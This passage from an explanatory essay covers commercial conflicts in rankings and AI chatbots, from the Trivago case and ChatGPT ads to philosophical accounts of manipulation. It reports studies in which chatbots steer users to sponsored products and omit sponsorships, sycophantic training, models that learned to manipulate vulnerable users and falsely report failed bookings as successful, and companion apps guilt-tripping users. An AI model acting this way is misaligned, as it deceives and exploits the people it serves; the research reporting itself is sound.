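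A hotel that offers a lower price on its own website may take bookings, and therefore commission, away from a booking site. Several European countries had restricted contracts that prevented hotels from doing this, but booking sites could still discourage it by moving such hotels down the results. *Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection* (2020), by the economists Matthias Hunold, Reinhold Kesler and Ulrich Laitenberger, compared hotels' positions with their prices on different sites and found that hotels ranked lower when they charged less elsewhere.

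If booking sites deliberately demote hotels that are cheaper elsewhere, travellers are less likely to see those hotels, and hotels have less reason to offer the lower price. But a ranking based purely on expected bookings would also move these hotels down, because people who find a room for less on another site will book it there. As with Amazon's brands, we can't tell from the order of the results alone whether the demotion is deliberate.

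An Australian court could examine how a site ranked its offers because it had evidence about the algorithm itself. The country's consumer regulator had sued Trivago, a site that compares the prices different booking sites charge for the same hotel. Trivago had promised in television adverts to help people find the best price, and it highlighted one offer for each hotel on its pages. In January 2020 the Federal Court found that the site's algorithm gave significant weight to how much each booking site paid Trivago per click. The company's own data showed that in 66.8% of listings the highlighted offer was not the cheapest.

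A more expensive offer might include breakfast or free cancellation, so not every one of those listings was a bad recommendation. But the court found that Trivago had misled people into thinking that the highlighted offers were the cheapest or had some other advantage, when often neither was true. In 2022 it ordered the company to pay A$44.7 million.

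## Chatbots and shopping assistants that recommend

A traveller who distrusted the offer that Trivago highlighted could still look at the others on the page. Someone who asks a chatbot where to stay may get only two or three names, with reasons that read like advice from a well-informed friend, and never see the hotels it left out. The chatbot may also have access to months of earlier conversations in which the person mentioned their budget or worries. A chatbot company could sell part of the advice itself, which readers would find much harder to skip than a paid place in a search site's list.

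### Ads in ChatGPT, Google and Amazon

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, for adults on its free plan and its cheap Go plan. By October, ads had reached 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation and, unless the user turns this off, to past chats. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that ads will always carry a "sponsored" label and appear separately from the answer. Its *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) also promises that ads will not influence answers, and states: "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

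EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the company separates ads from ChatGPT's answers. The advertising system has its own models and code. One language model reads the conversation and suggests ads, an auction picks the winner and sets the price, and another model writes a neutral introduction for the ad, which appears below the answer.

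The auction weights each bid by relevance, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone is planning a dinner. A meal-kit company bids $5 a click and its ad has a relevance of 0.4, while a grocer bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8. Multiplying bid by relevance gives the grocer 2.4 and the meal-kit company 2.0, so the grocer wins. In the standard version of such an auction, the grocer pays only as much as it needed to bid to win, which is $2.50 a click.

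If the separation works as described, advertisers can't pay for text in the answer. But OpenAI still earns more when conversations lead to clicks on ads, and outsiders can't check whether this affects how it trains the model that writes the answers. The company reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust. This is weak reassurance, because users would rarely know if they got a slightly worse answer.

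Google places some ads closer to the advice. In AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, it has tested shopping ads below the ordinary results, but MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* (2026) describes a paid listing, tagged "Sponsored", among the ordinary recommendations in the middle of an AI-written response. In May 2026 Google announced more formats in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026). In one, The Keyword reports, Google's Gemini model writes an ad to suit the search, and a separate explanation by Gemini appears beside it.

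Vidhya Srinivasan, who runs Google's advertising business, said that "the best ads must be answers", as quoted in PPC Land's *Google AI Mode ads blend into answers*. Google, like OpenAI, says that advertising doesn't influence the substance of its AI answers. But when an ad reads like the advice around it, readers may be able to recognise it only by its label.

Google also lets businesses make a special offer to a shopper who seems ready to buy, without changing the price for everyone else. That shopper benefits from the discount, but a company that can tell who needs one can also tell who would have paid full price.

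Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, has every conflict of interest that Amazon's search results have. In 2024 Amazon told advertisers that their ads could appear in Rufus and that Rufus might write accompanying text to suit the conversation.

OpenAI has had a stake in sales too. In September 2025 it introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT, for which merchants paid a fee on each purchase. It said at the time that product results were unsponsored, but that when several merchants sold the same product, it would take into account whether they had enabled the checkout.

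### Persuasion in a chatbot's recommendations

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested what happens when a company puts promotion into a chatbot's advice. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 and told them they would receive it afterwards. Software randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used a search page with sponsored books at the top, and the rest talked to one of five chatbots, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

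| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

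The detection score is the average, across participants, of the share of books each person named as promoted that really were promoted. Most participants noticed no bias, which counted as a zero. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias, but they usually identified the right books.

If people had chosen at random, the figure in the middle column would have been 20%. Replacing the search page with a chatbot made no significant difference, even though each search returned 50 books and the chatbot retrieved five at a time. Nearly all of the effect came from instructing the chatbot to persuade. The threefold gap between search and persuasion may overstate the chatbot's advantage in a real shop, because sponsored books gained almost nothing from being placed at the top of this search page, whereas on Amazon a product's position strongly affects how often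 people choose it.

The chatbots promoted sponsored books mainly by praising them and tying them to the reader's tastes, and rarely by inventing facts. They also added caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Conversations with more of these caveats were the most likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book, but the researchers did not vary the tactics at random, so they can't be sure the caveats caused those choices. A reader would have trouble spotting this tactic, because a lukewarm description of a rival book doesn't look like an ad.

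People chose sponsored products 5.7 percentage points less often with the labels and the warning, but the difference could be due to chance. The data are compatible with anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points, so labels may help somewhat. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, as part of a second study, which weakens the comparison. More than half of the people who were warned and could see the labels still chose a sponsored book. The researchers suggest that people can learn from a label which product is sponsored without realising that the chatbot's arguments are part of the promotion.

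It is less clear that the steering left people worse off. Participants could swap their book for $1, and about a third kept it, whichever version they had used. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about five percentage points in the three persuasion groups and hardly at all in the search group. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced people. But people can be happy with a book and still have missed one they would have liked more. The researchers also chose the sponsored books at random, whereas a real platform would promote whatever earned it the most.

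ChatGPT's ads sit below the answer and do not resemble the persuasive chatbot, but a newer format comes closer. In September OpenAI began testing "Sponsored Agents", which users can talk to after clicking an ad, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. These users have at least chosen to talk to a seller's representative, but the labelled version of the experiment suggests that knowing this may not protect them much.

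### When the company's instructions conflict with the user's interest

Salvi and colleagues ordered their chatbots to persuade, but Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, only gently suggested that 23 models favour certain airlines, which paid the booking company a commission. A simulated customer then asked for a flight, and the model had to recommend either a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of customer.

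Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, models recommended it to 64% of customers whose messages suggested they were well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. Rewording the suggestion made no significant difference.

To find out what the models were responding to, the researchers varied the commission and the customer's wealth and fitted this equation:

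log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

Here β measures how much the extra cost to the customer affects the recommendation, γ measures the effect of the company's commission, and α measures the tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of either. Most models had a high α. Most also responded to the customer's costs, but their response to the commission was less consistent. They mainly favoured the sponsor by default, regardless of how much the company stood to earn.

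This makes a chatbot harder to correct than the ranking rule with a weight λ on the platform's margin. An engineer can lower λ and predict the effect. When Wu and colleagues told models to serve only the customer, many recommended the sponsored flight less often but still did so sometimes, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often than before, in many cases over 90% of the time.

In another test, the customer asked to book a particular flight from an airline that was not a sponsor. GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored alternative in 88% of trials. The researchers found no false statements about either flight in any model's answers, but when models mentioned the sponsored flight, they left out its price 21% of the time on average and the sponsorship 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, which did well on the first test, failed to mention the sponsorship in 98% of these answers. A company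 can make sure the sponsorship is disclosed by printing the label itself, as OpenAI does, instead of relying on the model.

In the most worrying result, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender, which would probably harm the customer, in 71% of trials. All of these results come from simulated customers and models released in 2025 or earlier, so they do not describe how any company's shopping assistant behaves today. But they show that a company can't assume a generally helpful model will protect customers once its instructions mention a sponsor.

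Users can defend themselves to some extent. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the flight test on 12 models. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate of sponsored recommendations by the ten open models fell from 46.9% to 1.0%. A table puts the two prices side by side, which restores some of the ability to compare that people lose when they get one answer instead of a list. But users have to think to ask for a table, and it can include only the options and features that the assistant supplies.

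An assistant can also steer people by choosing which questions to ask. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) used 40 invented shopping cases. The sponsored product was the best choice in 16 of them. A language model made the final choice, and it picked the sponsored product in 40% of cases after neutral questions and in 70% after a question targeted to favour the sponsor. The targeted question made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none.

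Suppose a shopper wants a light laptop with a long battery life, and the sponsored one is light but runs down quickly. An assistant that asks only about weight can recommend the sponsored laptop and truthfully say that it matches the shopper's answers. The experiment involved no human shoppers, who might have mentioned the battery without being asked.

### Flattery learned from users' approval

Chatbots can also keep people talking longer than is good for them, even if nobody pays for a recommendation. Developers train chatbots partly on human judgements. People compare or rate answers, software learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. If people give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree, which researchers call sycophancy.

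OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 25 April 2025 and began to reverse it three days later because it praised poor ideas and encouraged users' anger and impulsive plans. In a post the following week, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

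The problem resembles choosing the weights in a feed's scoring formula. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users give a thumbs-up to 70% of honest answers and 85% of flattering ones. If thumbs-up ratings have weight *w*, the honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.7*w* on average and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.85*w*. When *w* is above about 1.3, the flattering answer scores higher, so training favours it.

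OpenAI's tests before the launch had the same weakness as social media companies' short experiments. A small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead. It quickly reversed the update, which suggests that it had used approval as a poor proxy for users' welfare rather than deliberately sacrificing their welfare for approval.

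A company that wants people to come back may still gain from milder flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the replies higher and were more willing to use the chatbot again.

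### Simulated users who are easy to manipulate

A chatbot's average behaviour can hide worse treatment of a few users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on ratings from simulated users, who asked for things like emotional support or help with a booking. The models reliably learned to win approval in harmful ways. One told a recovering addict who was struggling at work to take a little methamphetamine. Others claimed that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

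The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation. The model learned to recognise those users from what they wrote and manipulated them, while behaving normally with nearly everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of 100 conversations would find about two with such users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the change. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad answers during training, helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

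Williams and colleagues built the susceptibility into their simulated users and rewarded the models almost entirely for user approval. Real developers combine many training signals, and the GPT-4o update flattered users in general rather than singling out vulnerable ones. The simulation is therefore a reason to check whether deployed chatbots target vulnerable users, but it does not show that they do.

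### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

The evidence about companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, comes from products that people use. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School, examined 1,200 farewells across six apps. They had a language model play the user, hold a short conversation and say goodbye, then classified the app's reply.

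In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used an emotional tactic to keep the user there. Some made the user feel guilty for leaving, some hinted at a secret or a photo the user would miss, and some had the character act as if it could physically stop the user from going. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, never used these tactics, so a companion app can work without them. The audit can't show whether the other companies designed the replies, trained models on data that rewarded them or failed to remove them.

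De Freitas and colleagues also tested the tactics on about 3,300 American adults, using chatbots they had built. The most effective replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, not because they were enjoying the conversation. A ranking objective based on message counts would treat these extra messages as success, much as X's reply prediction once counted angry replies. But people who received the more coercive or needy replies also felt more manipulated and were more inclined to stop using the app. A company that measured only conversation length could therefore lose customers without knowing why.

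## Whether engagement optimisation is manipulation, and when it is wrong

Most people would call it manipulation when a companion app makes a user feel guilty for saying goodbye. A video feed that just starts the next clip is a harder case. Philosophers' accounts of manipulation differ on whether a manipulator must intend to manipulate and whether someone who knows what is going on can still be a victim.

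An invented case makes the accounts easier to compare. A viewer opens a video app at eleven at night, meaning to watch for 20 minutes. Whenever a video ends, the app starts the one it predicts the viewer will watch for longest, and the viewer is still watching at one in the morning. The company ranks videos by watch time, and it turned on autoplay because tests showed that autoplay increased viewing. Nobody at the company picked the videos or set out to exploit tired people. The viewer has read about how such feeds work.

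### Four accounts of manipulation

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it even by trying. One of their examples involves internal Facebook documents, reported by an Australian newspaper in 2017, about detecting when teenagers felt insecure. Facebook said it had never used this information to target adverts. If it had, the teenagers would probably not have known why an advert appeared at that moment.

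Autoplay itself is not hidden in this way, because the viewer can see the next video start and knows why. Susser and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about Uber's practice of offering drivers their next ride before the current one ends, since drivers may feel pressured but understand what is happening. The choice of video is less transparent. The viewer may know that the app predicts watch time without knowing which of their habits it uses, such as rarely leaving an argument unfinished after midnight. That part of the influence might count as manipulation, but only if the company intended to hide it.

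Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. In this account, beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and people should pay attention to what matters for the choice they face. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals, as Iago does when he makes Othello jealous without cause. The account has trouble with nagging, which seems manipulative but need not trick anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes Noggle's recent solution. People who give in to nagging act against their own better judgement, and Noggle counts this as a mistake too. On this view, manipulation is any influence that works by inducing mistakes.

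This fits a viewer who thinks at midnight that they ought to stop but carries on anyway. Someone who had set aside the whole evening for videos makes no such mistake, so the same feed could manipulate one person and not another. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, notes that Noggle's definition covers only intentional influence. In the 1996 version, what counts as falling short also depends on the influencer's standards. Engineers who sincerely believe that long viewing shows satisfaction are therefore not manipulating anyone, even if they are wrong. But they may be manipulating viewers if they know that viewers regret these nights and keep the ranking for the revenue.

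*(Online) Manipulation* (Klenk) holds that manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose their method without caring whether it reveals any reasons for doing so. Manipulation in this sense requires neither secrecy nor mistakes. *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk 2024) applies this to YouTube's "watch next" recommendations. The system's function is to keep people watching, and it does not select videos to show them reasons to watch. On this account, the feed in the invented case is manipulative every time, even on evenings when the viewer is glad to have stayed.

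Ranking videos by predicted survey answers might make the viewer much better off without changing Klenk's verdict. The feed would choose videos the viewer had good reason to watch, but Klenk's standard is whether the method is meant to reveal those reasons. An app that showed what each video was about and how long it lasted, and played it only if the viewer clicked, would come closer to meeting it.

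The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in 2016 that an action is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. A feed that pauses every half-hour so that users can choose whether to continue is less manipulative by this definition than one that never pauses, but someone still has to decide how much reflection is enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts in his 2025 book on manipulation that a precise definition can capture the everyday idea. He proposes a legal right against certain forms of manipulation, for which an approximate definition would be good enough. Lawmakers could then decide whether to restrict autoplay without first settling the philosophical dispute.

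| Account | Does manipulation require intention? | Can it affect someone who knows how it works? | Is the autoplay feed manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | No | Autoplay is not, but the choice of videos might be |
| Induced mistakes (Noggle) | Yes | Yes | Only if the company means to keep people watching against their better judgement |
| Indifference to reasons (Klenk) | No, a function is enough | Yes | Yes |
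| Too little reflection (Sunstein, 2016) | The definition leaves this open | Yes | It depends how much reflection is enough |

### When nobody intended it and the user knows

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tests different content, layouts and notifications and keeps whatever raises engagement. Such an algorithm could adopt tactics that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers respond that software can manipulate only in a looser sense. Others attribute the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

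The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only intend to get someone to do what they want and be reckless about how they achieve it. This standard suits companies well. The company in the invented case intends the viewer to keep watching and leaves the method to software. Whether that is reckless depends on what the company knows. A start-up that has never studied late-night use has some excuse, but Meta had less after 2020, when its own researchers described teenagers' weakness for novelty and reward.

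The other dispute is over whether knowing about an influence protects people from being manipulated by it. Susser and colleagues argue that once people recognise an influence, they can take it into account like any other consideration, so the decision remains their own. They accept that someone can try to manipulate a person who sees through the attempt, but say that such an attempt fails.

Klenk replies with the example of Zaire, who works in online marketing and knows how targeted adverts work. As her 30th birthday approaches, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She had no plans for children and tries to ignore the adverts, but she begins to have doubts. Klenk also objects that the hidden-influence view makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. That view could lead governments to educate the public instead of restraining the companies, and could even imply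 that victims are at fault for not noticing.

Two behavioural studies give Klenk some support. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most readers chose sponsored books despite labels and a warning. In the study by Allcott and colleagues, phone users foresaw their own habits but barely acted on what they foresaw. Neither study tested whether understanding autoplay helps people stop watching, but both suggest that a company can't assume it does.

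### Whether manipulation is always wrong

Under Klenk's account, much ordinary selling is manipulative. Klenk accepts this because the account doesn't make manipulation wrong by definition. Parents often get young children to do things without explaining why, and Klenk suspects that this is usually fine. A critic who uses this definition therefore still has to show what is wrong with the feed.

Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong. It seems acceptable to trick a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and playwrights do nothing wrong by playing on an audience's emotions. When manipulation is wrong, philosophers usually say this is because it harms the victim, interferes with their autonomy or disrespects them by operating them like a machine. The autonomy explanation is controversial. Sarah Buss points out that a manipulator usually relies on the victim to make a choice,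 so the victim has not lost the ability to choose. One reply is that people are less autonomous if pressure or false beliefs keep them from achieving the goals they have set themselves, as with the viewer who wanted to be asleep by midnight.

Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right. If Gibert is correct, critics of a feed can skip the dispute over how to define manipulation and examine what the feed does to people.

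### The argument that addicting users is wrong

Bhargava and Velasquez, in *Ethics of the Attention Economy*, take this more direct approach. Their 2021 paper in Business Ethics Quarterly argues that it is wrong for social media companies to addict their users, and takes no position on whether the companies intend to. The first part of the argument is about harm and has four premises:

1. Companies design their platforms in ways that addict some users.
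2. Addiction to social media causes serious harm.
3. The platforms could provide most of their benefits without the features that make them addictive.
4. It is wrong to cause people serious harm that the benefits do not require.

The first three premises are largely empirical. To support the first, Bhargava and Velasquez point to three kinds of design. Refreshing a feed, like playing a slot machine, brings unpredictable rewards. "Like" buttons and Snapchat's streaks, which count how many days in a row two friends have exchanged pictures, use people's desire for approval and their sense of obligation. Endless scrolling removes the end of the page, where people used to decide whether to go on. Bhargava and Velasquez acknowledge that research on these mechanisms was still very limited. The mechanisms' effects are also hard to separate from those of friends and content.

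To show how serious the harm is, Bhargava and Velasquez use the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a dignified life requires. They argue that addiction to social media damages seven of them, including health, emotional life, play and the ability to plan one's own life, and so violates people's rights. Most of their evidence is correlational, a problem they recognise, so they also cite studies that followed people over time and an experiment in which people who gave up Facebook were less depressed a week later.

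The much larger deactivation experiment by Allcott and colleagues found only small average improvements. This doesn't refute the second premise, which is about addicted users, not average ones. Even if only 2% of a billion users were addicted, that would be 20 million people. But the experiment can't confirm the premise either, because it didn't measure the effect on addicted users separately.

Basing the argument on self-control problems instead of addiction could strengthen it, because self-control problems are better documented and affect many more people. The harm to each person is then usually smaller, though. Someone who loses half an hour a day to a feed has a real complaint, but calling this a violation of human dignity would be an exaggeration.

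The third premise is most plausible for features such as autoplay and streaks, which a company could switch off without removing any posts or friends. It is less clear for ranking, because the predictions that keep people scrolling also help them find things they value. Company trials, such as Facebook's use of predicted dismissals, suggest that partial changes are possible.

The fourth premise is a moral claim that few would reject outright, although societies tolerate some avoidable risks, such as those of alcohol. It applies most clearly when a company knows that a feature harms people and could remove it with little loss to everyone else.

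### Comparisons with other addictive products

Bhargava and Velasquez add that social media companies insult their users as well as harming them. The companies use each person's behaviour to learn what will keep them on the feed, whereas a cigarette does not adapt to each smoker. Users therefore help to build the product that addicts them. Bhargava and Velasquez argue that this treats users' interests as if they did not matter at all.

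Whether it is insulting to use the data that users supply depends on what the company does with it. A bookseller who remembers a customer's purchases also uses them to sell more books, and most customers are grateful. Engineers who mistake compulsion for enjoyment, as the host does in the potato chip example of Kleinberg and colleagues, are careless but not contemptuous. The charge of contempt is more convincing against a company that has measured the harm and optimises for engagement anyway.

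The last part of the argument is about exploitation, which Bhargava and Velasquez define as taking advantage of someone's vulnerability for one's own ends in a way that disrespects them. The first vulnerability they identify is craving, which drug dealers also exploit. The second is that people can't avoid the internet the way a recovering gambler can avoid casinos. They need it for work, school and medical results, and every use of a phone or computer can revive the urge to scroll.

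This comparison moves rather quickly from the internet to social media, since someone can read a medical result online without a TikTok account. But avoiding social media also has drawbacks, as the students who feared missing out show, and it is hard to do without the phone the app runs on.

The paper also compares platforms funded by advertising with cigarette companies and Netflix. A cigarette company would not mind if its customers threw their cigarettes away. Netflix also uses autoplay but, unlike these platforms, doesn't need its customers to watch for long. The cigarette example is somewhat artificial, because hardly anyone would keep buying cigarettes without smoking them. Netflix is a more useful comparison, since it shows that a company can offer similar entertainment with less to gain from each extra hour of viewing.

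### Novels, free choice and paternalism

Defenders of engagement optimisation can reply that all successful entertainment holds people's attention, and few people think a thriller writer wrongs a reader who stays up to finish the book. In a discussion published by American Compass, one speaker compared Facebook's desire to keep people using its features with the way writers try to lure readers on to the next page.

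Unlike a feed, a novel is the same for everyone, its author can't see where a particular reader's attention flags, and it ends. Television is a closer comparison. Broadcasters have long sold viewers' attention to advertisers and used ratings to choose programmes. Bhargava and Velasquez accept that television companies have the same incentive to addict people, but argue that a feed differs because it continuously adapts to each individual. This is a difference of degree, so anyone who condemns the feed should be willing to criticise a television channel to the extent that it does the same thing.

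Another defence is that users are free to leave. This matters because it means companies are not coercing anyone, and many people do use these apps about as much as they want to. But when Bhargava and Velasquez described how to deactivate a Facebook account, leaving was harder than joining. The user had to find the right option in a menu of 13 items, then in another of five. Facebook then showed photographs of friends with captions saying that they would miss the user, asked for a reason, suggested an alternative to leaving and asked for confirmation. To come back, the user only had to log in. Sunstein calls such deliberate obstacles "sludge". A company that uses this defence has a particular duty not to obstruct users who want to leave.

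The philosophers Timothy Aylsworth and Clinton Castro accept part of the free-choice defence. In *Kantian Ethics and the Attention Economy* (2024), they argue that people have a moral duty to protect their autonomy from problematic uses of technology. Kant held that we must never treat humanity, in ourselves or in others, merely as a means, and by humanity he meant above all the capacity to set goals and pursue them. A person who lets a phone take over their evenings neglects that capacity.

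But Aylsworth and Castro argue that we also have duties to protect other people's autonomy. By that reasoning, a user's failure to resist does not excuse a company that made resisting harder. This argument has an advantage over one based on mental health because it can apply to a viewer who keeps abandoning their own plans but never becomes depressed. Its weakness is that almost anything tempting can interfere with someone's plans, so a Kantian still has to say how much interference is too much.

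Restricting feeds may also be paternalistic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Sarah Skwire's objection to two economists who called various marketing practices manipulative. Skwire suspected they did so because they considered the resulting purchases irrational. Experts who reason this way can use the charge of manipulation to dismiss other people's choices, especially the choices of people with less power.

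A critic can avoid this by relying on users' own judgement. With a tool like the one Allcott and colleagues tested, people decide for themselves how much use is too much and set their own limits. Bhargava and Velasquez suggest leaving addictive features off by default, and anyone who likes autoplay could still turn it on. A compulsory time limit for all adults would be harder to justify, since it would also restrict people whose use matches their plans.

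Having to choose some default doesn't justify a company in choosing one because it keeps people watching when they would rather stop. The company might answer that no default is neutral, but the encyclopedia contains a good reply to this kind of argument. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle one of them to shove a rival for a job out of the door.

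### What managers owe shareholders

Managers may say that their duty is to earn money for shareholders and that legislators should set the limits. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), the philosopher Joseph Heath accepts that managers should normally pursue profit, because competition for profit usually leads companies to make what people want at a low price. But competition has this result only under certain conditions. For example, customers need to know what they are buying, and companies must not impose costs on outsiders. Heath argues that managers should not profit from breakdowns in these conditions, known as market failures, even when the law allows it. A company that earns more by polluting a river has not provided the benefit that justifies letting it seek profit.

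Suppose, with invented numbers, that a change to a feed brings in $2 million of advertising revenue, while users lose sleep and free time that they would have paid $5 million to keep. Leaving aside any gain to advertisers, users lose $3 million more than the company gains. In Heath's view, the company's duty to shareholders can't justify the change if the loss results from a market failure.

When users act against their own better judgement, the result is not obviously a market failure. The usual lists of market failures include harm to outsiders and poorly informed customers, but not always poor self-control. Becker and Murphy would deny that these users had acted against their judgement. The collective trap described by Bursztyn and colleagues is a clearer case, because it harms outsiders whether or not anyone has trouble with self-control.

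A manager can also object that if one company holds back alone, it will lose users to less scrupulous rivals. This is a fair point about how much one company can achieve. It is also a good reason to support rules that bind every company, and it makes lobbying against such rules hard to defend.

### Children and vulnerable adults

The defences based on free choice apply only to people who can look after their own interests. Children are still developing that ability, which is why few people object when parents restrict what they do. Bhargava and Velasquez point out that a ten-year-old can't legally buy cigarettes or gamble in a casino but faces few barriers online, and can often get round a minimum age by entering a false date of birth. A company therefore can't defend a feed for children by saying that the children chose it or could leave.

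The case for protecting children does not depend on a diagnosis of addiction. The Prindle Institute, which publishes essays on ethics, notes that there may be better ways to explain how platforms wrong young people. One possible explanation is that feeds get in the way while children are still working out what they care about. An adult who scrolls instead of playing the guitar has at least had the chance to find out whether they like playing, but a child may never start. Children's need to discover their interests is also a reason not to keep teenagers off social media altogether, because some find interests and friends there that they would not find at home.

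Some adults are vulnerable too. Bhargava and Velasquez cite studies linking internet addiction to low self-control and neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. Companies should not treat these adults like children, and usually can't tell who they are. But a ranking tuned to total watch time can still end up favouring whatever keeps them watching.

Suppose nine of a company's ten viewers each watch for 30 minutes a day and the other, who finds it very hard to stop, watches for five hours. That one viewer accounts for more than half of the total, 300 of 570 minutes. The company then tests a change that makes this person watch 10% more and everyone else 10% less. The heavy viewer adds 30 minutes and the other nine together lose 27, so total viewing rises and the test counts as a success. Yet the product has become less appealing to nine of the ten viewers and harder to put down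 for the one who already had the most trouble stopping.

The company could avoid this result without deciding which adults are vulnerable. If it asked viewers whether they were glad of the time they spent, and weighted each person's answer equally, the tenth viewer would no longer count ten times as much as anyone else.

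## Honesty, disclosure and conflicts of interest in recommendation

When a friend recommends a restaurant, people take it to mean that they would enjoy it. Shops and feeds use the same language for items that software has picked, in headings such as "recommended for you" and "best match". Whether these headings are honest depends on how users understand them and on what the company knows about its own ranking.

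### What a recommendation label claims

On the weakest reading, "recommended for you" means only that software chose the item using data about the user. That is nearly always true, even if the software chose the item for its profit margin. On a stronger reading, the company is saying it expects the item to suit the user. "Best match" goes further and implies that nothing else on offer fits the search better.

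Users seem to rely on something like the stronger reading. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on the film site MovieLens, varying which films each person saw recommended and asking what people expected of films they had not watched. Recommendations increased viewing by more than added attention alone could explain. They also changed people's expectations, especially of films people had been least sure about, so people were treating a recommendation as information about quality.

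Some users also say that payment should not influence recommendations. One person interviewed for *Practitioners Versus Users* (2022) wanted recommendations based on word of mouth, not on merchants' advertising fees. Another assumed that any newly recommended shop had paid a lot to be there. A few interviews can't show how common these views are, but the second view suggests that hidden payments also hurt honest platforms, because users may suspect them of taking payments too.

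### Lying, misleading and withholding

A company lies if it says something it believes to be false to make people believe it. It misleads by implication if it says or shows something true in a way that predictably leaves a false impression. It withholds if it leaves out something relevant. Withholding is often harmless, since no company can tell a customer everything, but it is hard to defend when the customer is relying on the company's advice and the missing fact would change how they judged that advice. The EU's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)* similarly distinguishes misleading actions from misleading omissions.

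A shop that sells a position in its search results without labelling it doesn't tell shoppers that the position was paid for, and usually misleads them as well. The Dutch consumer regulator, ACM, advises businesses in its *Rules regarding the ranking of search results* that shoppers expect "natural" results and often click on one of the first without considering its quality or relevance.

The shop lies if it also denies that money affects the order. The loan comparison site LendEDU called its information "objective", "accurate" and "unbiased", but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that it sold its rankings to the highest bidder. The FTC also alleged that staff, relatives and friends had written or made up 90% of the company's 126 reviews on Trustpilot, all with five stars. In 2020, LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000 to settle the case.

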